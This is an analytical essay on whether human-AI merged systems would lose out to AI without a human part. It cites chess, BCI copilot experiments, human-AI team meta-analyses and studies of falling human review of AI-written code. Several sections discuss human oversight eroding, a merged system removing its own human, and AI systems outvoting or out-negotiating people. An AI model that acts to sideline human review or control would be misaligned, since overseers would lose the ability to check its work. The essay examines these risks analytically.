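In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, because the machines did the calculating that had given him his advantage.

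In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops did better than Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. But the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three computers at once. Kasparov thought they won because they were good at questioning the engines and choosing between their suggestions. At that time, knowing when to trust a machine apparently mattered more than chess talent or computing power.

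Chess engines have since become much stronger than any person. In correspondence chess, players may use them freely and can think about a move for days or weeks, as The Spectator Australia explains. A slow brain is therefore hardly a handicap in correspondence chess, and if people could still improve on the engines' moves, they should be able to do it there.

Before strong chess engines, the best correspondence players won by wide margins. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a veteran of the game, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Jon Edwards won the 32nd in October 2022. In that final, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a US Chess forum discussion, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. One commenter there also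 remembered a recent tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

So many draws are weak evidence that the person no longer adds anything. Draws become more common as players make fewer mistakes, with or without computers. Fewer than a quarter of the classical games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner. If good play by both sides nearly always leads to a draw, a person with useful ideas will mostly draw too. Someone whose ideas doubled their chance of winning from 1 to 2 percent would win one more game in every hundred, which nobody would notice in a single championship. The championship also has no engines playing on their own to compare the players with.

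People can still lose games by failing to move. Several players ran out of time in the world cup for Chess 960, which uses shuffled starting positions. The cup's final ended in June 2026. The correspondence chess site KSzGK complains in *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* that these forfeits significantly disturbed the results, and adds that illness, death or neglect can interrupt events that last for years. The last-placed player in Edwards's final may have had similar trouble, because a forum member who checked a couple of his losses with the engine Stockfish found that the final positions were even.

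A correspondence player today may therefore resemble the clerk who has to sign every loading sheet. The game can't continue without them, but their opinion of the moves may hardly affect it. Readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* discussed a scoring system that would restore some differences between players by splitting the points 3–1 when a drawn game ends with one side ahead in material. One objected that computers were now playing each other, which already happens without people in a separate engine championship.

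If this is right, faster neurons would not help. The players have plenty of time, and if they have lost influence, it is because the engines judge positions better.

### A robotic arm with a copilot

An AI copilot for a BCI is software that guesses what the user is trying to do and helps finish it. Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles tested two of them in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), one for a computer cursor and one for a robotic arm. The users wore electrodes on the scalp, which pick up much weaker and noisier signals than an implant does.

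Four people completed the experiments, one of them paralysed. That participant steered by attempting to move the left leg, the right leg or both. Two more people controlled a cursor in pilot sessions but then left for personal reasons. The researchers also tried two other paralysed people for a day each, but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. The results therefore come from people whose signals were fairly easy to read.

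The researchers also had to make sure the system was reading intended movements and not eye movements, since people look where they want the cursor to go. They trained the decoder on a task in which the instruction "left leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen. Afterwards, they could not work out the target's position from the decoder's internal signals reliably better than chance.

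In the cursor test, the user had to reach one of eight targets within 24 seconds and hold the cursor there for half a second. The copilot multiplied the paralysed participant's hit rate by 3.9, according to the study's abstract, which Lee reprints in *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*.

In the robotic arm task, the user had to move a particular block to a particular cross on a table with four of each. A camera and a vision model located the blocks and crosses. When the user steered the arm to within 2.54 centimetres of one of them, the copilot lowered the arm and picked up or put down the block. Without the copilot, the user had to hold the arm steady over the right spot.

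| Participant | Trials each way | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 (paralysed) | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| H1 | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| H2 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| H4 | 32 | 12 | 30 |

Together, the four participants succeeded in 22 percent of trials without the copilot and 65 percent with it. The paralysed participant went from never succeeding to succeeding about a third of the time.

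The software made nearly all the small decisions, such as exactly where to stop and when to close the gripper. The brain supplied the direction of movement, which determined the block and the cross. The user's choice among 16 possible pairings carried only 4 bits, but if the user had steered towards a different block, the arm would have picked that one up. The brain therefore had a great deal of influence although it made few of the decisions. The researchers told the participants which blocks to move, so the experiment shows that people can pass a choice through such a device but doesn't test whether they would form their own goals with it.

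The brain also wasn't clearly the slowest part, since the arm had to wait five seconds after each pick or place before it could start another. The main difficulty was noise, which the copilot could overcome because the user had so few possible goals.

The system sometimes inferred the user's goal incorrectly. In four of the paralysed participant's early trials with a series of blocks, the arm acted only on the object that scored highest in a formula using distance and the direction of movement. Twice the arm reached a cross and failed to put the block down, and once it picked up the wrong block. Each mistake delayed the participant by between 5 and 18 seconds. The rule that caused these mistakes was meant to help, but with a noisy connection the user had no quick way to override it.

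Other designs leave even more to the software. Meunier, Žák and colleagues (2024), in *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface*, describe a system in which the user supplies high-level intentions and an AI agent works out the details of a conversation. They want it to help people with cognitive impairments, who can't use an ordinary BCI because it relies on abilities they have lost. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, discusses a study by Douglas and colleagues in which several users directed several robots. Giving the robots more autonomy reduced the users' workload without reducing accuracy. Both designs use a slow, narrow channel efficiently by sending goals through it, but the software then has to infer more of what the person meant.

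### Do teams beat their better member?

A person who works with AI may do better than they would alone and still do worse than the AI would alone. Researchers compare results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.35 means the team scored 3.5 points lower on average.

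*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from more than 100 experimental studies. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). Teams usually did better than either partner when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

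Most of those studies used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. It includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better partner (−0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

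The second comparison rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The analysis included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so most of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. It also combines speed, accuracy and creative quality in one measure of performance, so we can't tell from it whether human slowness held the teams back.

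A team of a person and an AI can be less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an AI answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right 72 percent of the time. In another 18 percent of cases only the AI is right, and in 8 percent only the person is. If they settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, the team would be right 85 percent of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

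To beat the AI, the person has to know when to overrule it. If they accept its answer in 90 percent of the disagreements where it is right, they must overrule it in at least 23 percent of those where it is wrong. Perfect judgement about whom to trust would raise the team to 98 percent. Kasparov saw this skill in the winners of 2005, and it becomes harder to use as the machine's mistakes become rarer and less obvious.

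The person in these teams had real influence and often used it badly. If the person had changed nothing, the team would have scored the same as the AI alone, so these losses don't support the claim that the human part has no influence.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when the partners divided a task than when they didn't. This comparison is exploratory, since the studies with a division of labour may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits the robotic arm experiment, where the person chose the block, the software handled the grip, and neither corrected the other's part.

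### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which other developers normally review before anyone adds it to the main version.

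The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for all of that. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. They think the company was close to an ideal case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

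The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

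For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 310. People used to comment on about 39 of the 100 and now commented on about 65 of the 310. The number of reviewers had also grown by half, so each reviewer commented on only about a tenth more. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. It seems that each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and as the work grew, most of the extra changes got a quick approval or no human attention.

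Unlike the software in the 100-hour job, this company mostly stopped waiting for people. Its output doubled because it let people examine a smaller share of what the AI wrote. This kind of gradual loss of human influence makes the speed objection worrying. It could happen without anyone deciding that human judgement was unimportant, because the company had a target for accepted changes but none for how carefully people read them.

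It is less clear whether this did any harm. The company didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the old reviews had added little. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss serious failures, undiscovered defects, and code that will be hard to maintain.

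Human slowness did cause some delay. After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from their first human review to acceptance than the same developers' other work of similar size. But slow review can't explain why AI helped much more in newer projects than in older ones. Developers who took up AI wrote 44 percent more pull requests in projects begun since 2022, and only about 12 percent more in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The same people worked on both. Old code may be harder for AI tools to change, although the newer projects also used more modern programming languages.

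### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Accepted changes still have to become finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and the number of releases (packaged versions for users) rose by only 30 percent.

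The gain shrinks at almost every stage. These are the effects of agents that work alongside a developer:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with new human effort, and the elasticity of substitution that best fits the data is 0.25. That is close to the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, and it is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the elasticity between a person and the AI they work with. But they estimated it from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022. When they used it to predict how much newer agents would increase pull requests, their prediction was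 far too low, probably because the agents also do some of the later work.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the size of the bottleneck. If every release needs the same number of commits, and commits come 2.8 times as fast, a 30 percent rise in releases means that about 64 percent of the original work has not sped up. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. That 64 percent would include people reviewing code and deciding what to build, but also everything else that takes time between writing a program and releasing it.

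Some of the shortfall may not be real. AI tools tend to write longer code for the same job, which inflates the number of lines, though this can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, and found that commits rose by 23 percent after people adopted it. If part of the AI gain comes from this timing, the true increase in coding is smaller, and so is the gap. Releases also lag behind code, and the study followed developers for only 30 weeks. Releases vary in size too, so a developer who puts twice as many features into each one would show no gain in the number of releases.

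What happens to an app after release depends even less on the speed of the programmer's brain. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be worse, or users may not have time to find and try them. If users lack the time, the limit is customers' attention, which joining developers' brains to AI would not increase.

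These studies don't show exactly how much of the shortfall is due to slow people. The best direct evidence of a human limit comes from the company He and colleagues studied, where the number of careful reviews stayed nearly constant, but output still doubled. The gap between commits and releases is large enough for human work to be an important cause, but Demirer and colleagues inferred the bottleneck from output counts and did not measure how long anyone spent thinking.

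The two studies also suggest different reasons why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose as they used AI more, perhaps because people learned to work better with it, but the researchers couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, didn't keep improving, while early users of Claude Code improved sharply when Anthropic released a better model. This suggests that most of the progress came from the AI.

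### How much do people still do in AI research?

AI companies report that people are still closely involved in their research. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. Anthropic reported that, by its own measurement, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August.

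Neither number measures how much influence the people had. An intervention might be a correction that saves a six-hour task or a click that grants permission to use a file. If all the interventions at OpenAI were essential, removing people would have turned more than half of those successes into failures. A person may also have chosen the goal of a project that Claude leads.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined how often people review AI research code, using public GitHub code from 224 organisations. By the end of the period studied, at least 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such traces, a share that had hardly changed since early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but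 that gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted.

The decline is concentrated among the people the study calls fleet operators, whose review rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before they had agents, so they already worked with less review than others. They may also read their agents' code themselves, which would not count as formal review because they are its authors. But anyone who runs many agents at once has less time to read what each one writes.

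## Would rivals without a biological part displace merged systems?

The software company whose engineers doubled their output did so partly by letting people check a smaller share of the work. A competitor that kept checking everything would probably have fallen behind, at least by that measure. The selection argument applies the same reasoning to people joined to AI:

1. A merged system has to wait for its biological part, and waiting costs time.
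2. As AI improves, the brain's contribution eventually stops making up for the wait.
3. From then on, AI systems without a brain do better than merged ones.
4. Customers, investors and armies choose what does better, so merged systems lose ground or stop consulting the person.

This could happen even if nobody wanted to push people aside.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Yampolskiy supports implants for disabled people and thinks a link to AI would make him superhuman in many ways today. But he argues that in the long run both parts of a hybrid have to contribute something. Once he is no longer smarter or more creative than the software, he expects the system to treat him as a bottleneck and remove him, "explicitly or implicitly", from any participation. His argument doesn't depend on rivals, because the merged system removes its own biological part,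 but competition would give the system's owners a reason to let that happen.

Fridman replied that being of little use is different from being a bottleneck, and that people still have an appendix. Yampolskiy answered that a useless part wastes energy, and Fridman said that people are quite energy-efficient. Fridman's argument is stronger, because a brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a single AI chip, and a part can't slow the system down if nothing waits for it. But if the software waits for the person, the system loses time, and if it doesn't, the person remains in the system with as little use as an appendix. Competition might therefore leave many merged systems in existence, with very little for the people in them to do.

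Yampolskiy and Kaj Sotala had made this point years earlier, in their 2015 survey of proposals for dealing with the risks of advanced AI. They thought brain emulation more promising than implants, partly because a slow biological part would hold back anyone who still had one. They also cited the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who thought computers would surpass brains by so much that a hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI, making the merger pointless. They noted that even Kurzweil had said connecting brains to computers would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades. A later version of the survey still lists merging among the short-term proposals that deserve more study. This is consistent with their doubts, since merging could be useful for those decades even if it eventually failed.

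### The cyborg horse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI, think merged systems would arrive too late to compete. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. They grant that a cyborg horse could in principle keep up with a racing car, but argue that nobody would have finished one before racing cars existed, even with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market car.

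They also ask what good it would do a person to control ten computers by thought if an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster. The AI would control a hundred thousand times as many computers at ten thousand times the speed, a combined advantage of a factor of a billion. These numbers are only illustrative, though, and today's best models write about thirty times as fast as people talk.

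Augmentation could answer the timing problem by speeding itself up. *How Humans Will Achieve Immortality by Transcending Biology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a loop in which everyone at Neuralink gets an implant that makes them better at designing implants, then builds a better one, and so on. But AI companies can run the same loop with shorter rounds. Almost three years after its first patient's operation, Neuralink was only starting its pivotal trial, and its implant doesn't make anyone smarter. If a round of implants takes three years and a round of AI models takes four months, AI gets nine rounds for each round of implants. With a 10 percent improvement per round, after three years AI would be 2.4 times as good as at the start, and the engineers 1.1 times as good.

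Another weakness of the analogy is that a horse and a car are separate and compete for the same job, while a merged system contains an AI, which can be the same one its rivals use. The merged system is more like a car with a passenger who sometimes asks it to stop. As long as its owner can also get better AIs when they appear, it falls behind only by the time the person adds. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that brain technology won't make people as capable as superintelligent AI, but this doesn't imply that a system with a person in it must be much worse than one without.

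They still want people to augment themselves, because smarter humans might help find a way out of the danger even without keeping pace with AI.

### When is speed worth having?

How much the passenger costs depends on what else the system has to wait for. These are invented but plausible examples:

| Job | Time without the person | Time waiting for the person | Total compared with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
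| Buying shares in a fast market | 1 millisecond | 10 seconds | 10,001 times as long |
| Changing a program | 3 hours | 5 hours | 2.7 times as long |
| Running a laboratory project | 1 year | 100 hours | 1.01 times as long |

If waiting for the person adds a fraction d to the time and their judgement adds a fraction v to the value of the result, the merged system produces (1 + v)/(1 + d) times as much value per hour as its rival, so it stays ahead as long as v is greater than d. In the laboratory, the person has to make the result only 1.1 percent more valuable, which one good decision about what to test could easily do. In share trading, they would have to make a purchase ten thousand times more valuable, which no judgement could do. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite trading as a field where firms have already taken people out of individual decisions, and they expect the same wherever the stakes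 are high, opponents are active and speed matters.

The laboratory figure is a little generous because it leaves out the time people spend asleep or at home. If the 100 hours are worked in 40-hour weeks and the project stops whenever people are off work, they take two and a half weeks, or nearly 5 percent of the year.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei describes how the outside world would limit fast AI. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. These copies would still have to wait for cells to grow and for animals to respond to drugs, often in a series of experiments that each depend on the last. They might also lack data, as particle physicists do now, and they would have to respect laws and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei therefore suggests asking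 how much more intelligence would help with a given task, since extra pilots help an air force only if it has planes for them.

He is still very optimistic about biology. AI for Less Suffering quotes his prediction of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. That only matches the low end of his range for the speed of the AI itself, even with millions of copies. One of his reasons for optimism has little to do with speed. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Cleverer researchers might have noticed sooner, without faster experiments.

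Amodei's numbers are a forecast about an AI that didn't exist when he wrote, although his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* keeps the same definition. In 2026, researchers found much smaller gains at Anthropic and among developers on GitHub. Even in software, something other than the model's speed still limits the pace of much of the work.

This protection for slow brains may not last. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of the limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that a given bottleneck is unavoidable. If new methods cut the year of laboratory work to a month, the person's 100 hours would add 14 percent to it instead of 1.1 percent, so the person's judgement would have to be worth more to justify the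 delay.

Working on many projects at once would also strain the person. Amodei thinks hundreds of important biological discoveries are waiting to be made and that most don't depend on one another. At 100 hours of human judgement each, a hundred projects would need 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work. A merged system with one brain would have to take on fewer projects, bring in more people or consult its person less about each one.

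### Ownership, law and trust

A person gives a merged system some advantages unrelated to thinking. Under current law, people can own property, sign contracts and vote, but software can't, so a rival without any human would have trouble opening a bank account. Some people will also want a human doctor or judge even if software gives the same answer, and improving the software won't change that.

But these advantages help people more than they help merged systems. An owner who lets her software run unsupervised has the same legal rights as one whose brain is connected to it, and she doesn't slow it down. A patient who wants a human doctor can see that a doctor is in the room, but not whether the doctor chose the treatment. Law and trust could easily keep people signing off on decisions that software makes.

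Ownership also affects what happens to those who lose the competition. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924. The horses could always have found work at some wage, but that wage eventually became too low to pay for their feed.

Falling behind doesn't always end like that. Suppose merged firms and their rivals start at the same size, and the merged firms grow by 20 percent a year. Rivals growing by 21 percent a year would take about 83 years to become twice as large as the merged firms, while rivals growing by 40 percent would take four and a half years. In both cases the merged firms keep growing, and they would shrink only if the rivals took something they needed, such as customers, electricity or land. People can also live on what they own, which horses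 couldn't. Robin Hanson has suggested that humans might end up like pensioners, who keep their savings although younger people could in principle join together and take them.

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that relying on legal protection would be safe. Much smarter AI systems could respect property rights and still talk people into one bad trade after another. The law could also change. In the Fridman interview, Yampolskiy mentions his earlier paper on what might happen if AI systems had civil rights. They could copy themselves quickly and outvote humans. Legal protection therefore lasts only as long as people, or AI systems that care about them, have enough power to maintain it.

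### Could competitors agree to wait?

Competition has this effect only if companies and governments are free to compete. In September 2026, Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification that he saw some encouraging signs. Leaders of the top AI companies had suggested that they might be open to pausing, at least two companies had paused their most advanced research for a couple of weeks, and perhaps 1,200 employees had signed a letter asking the government to help them slow down. He said that no company stops for long on its own because it expects the others to carry on and take its place. Everyone therefore has to stop at the same time, which he thinks would take pressure from both the United States and China.

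Two firms deciding whether their AI should wait for people would face the same problem. Suppose each earns 10 if both wait. If only one stops waiting, it earns 15 and the other earns 4, and if both stop, each earns 8. Each firm earns more by not waiting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both wait than if both stop. A fine of 6 for not waiting would make waiting the better choice, since a firm that stopped would earn 9 instead of 10 if the other waited, and 2 instead of 4 if the other stopped.

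A pause in training would work differently from that fine. It would delay more capable models and so give people more time in which their judgement still adds something, but it wouldn't stop a company from removing people from the work that existing models do. A rule that certain decisions need a human would address this directly, but it would also have to specify how much time the human gets. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe missile defence systems in which the operator has only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, and that might be enough to satisfy a law requiring human approval.

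Yampolskiy thinks even a long pause would not be enough. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence that still allows narrow AI tools. If such a ban held, the most dangerous rivals would never exist. People would also have less reason to merge, because they would have less to keep up with.

### The case for merging anyway

Altman argued in his 2017 post that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario", citing conflict rather than speed. He thinks two species will fight if both want to be dominant, so he would rather have a single team whose members all care about each other. He also thinks superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first, so he doesn't consider a future in which people stay ahead without merging.

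Altman's argument could be right even if the brain adds nothing, because a slow member can still belong to a team. But it assumes that merging would leave only one species. If some AI systems stay separate, merged humans will still have a competitor, and a slow brain won't hold it back. Altman's examples of a merge already under way also give little reassurance that people would keep much influence within it. He says that phones tell people what to do and that social media feeds determine how they feel. In a later essay, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he writes that "the merge happens slowly". If so, unmerged AI may be ahead for many years.

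Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues for merging as a way to keep control. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he expects everyone to have the equivalent of a company of AI workers, first ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. People's achievements would depend less on their technical skill than on the goals they chose. He doubts that people could follow what so many workers were doing without a closer connection to machines, most likely through a wearable device that reads brain activity.

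Ball comes closer than Altman to answering the speed objection, because he names something the brain might add. People know a lot that they have never put into words, and a brain link might let AI use it. An AI connected to an editor's brain might learn what she dislikes about a paragraph before she could explain it, which would make her input more worth waiting for. But the advantage could be temporary, because software that has learned her taste can be copied and used without her.

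He writes that nobody knows whether such technology would let people keep pace with AI, but that humans may lose their primacy if they don't try. He also expects people who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and wants governments to protect those who opt out. The selection argument extends his reasoning, since whatever puts a merged person ahead of an unmerged one might put an AI without a person ahead of both. But if governments can protect people who refuse to merge, they may also be able to protect merged people from AI.

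### Is displacement inevitable?

Rivals without a biological part would displace merged systems if all of these conditions held:

- The job involves little waiting for anything except the person.
- Software does everything the person did about as well, including working out what people want.
- The merged system really does wait for its person.
- Falling behind costs merged systems something they can't do without, such as customers or energy.
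- No law, agreement or owner's preference keeps people involved, or rivals can operate where none applies.

Financial trading at millisecond speeds already meets these conditions. Laboratory research fails the first condition for now and probably the second. Household spending fails the last condition when a family wants its own wishes to decide it, because the family then has no reason to replace itself with something faster.

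AI progress is making the first two conditions more likely to be met, and nothing in the argument shows that it will stop before they are. The last two depend largely on what people do about ownership and law while they still have the power to decide. It is therefore too strong to say that rivals will "inevitably" displace merged systems in general, though this may be true in markets and wars, where a slow participant can lose everything before any rule protects it.
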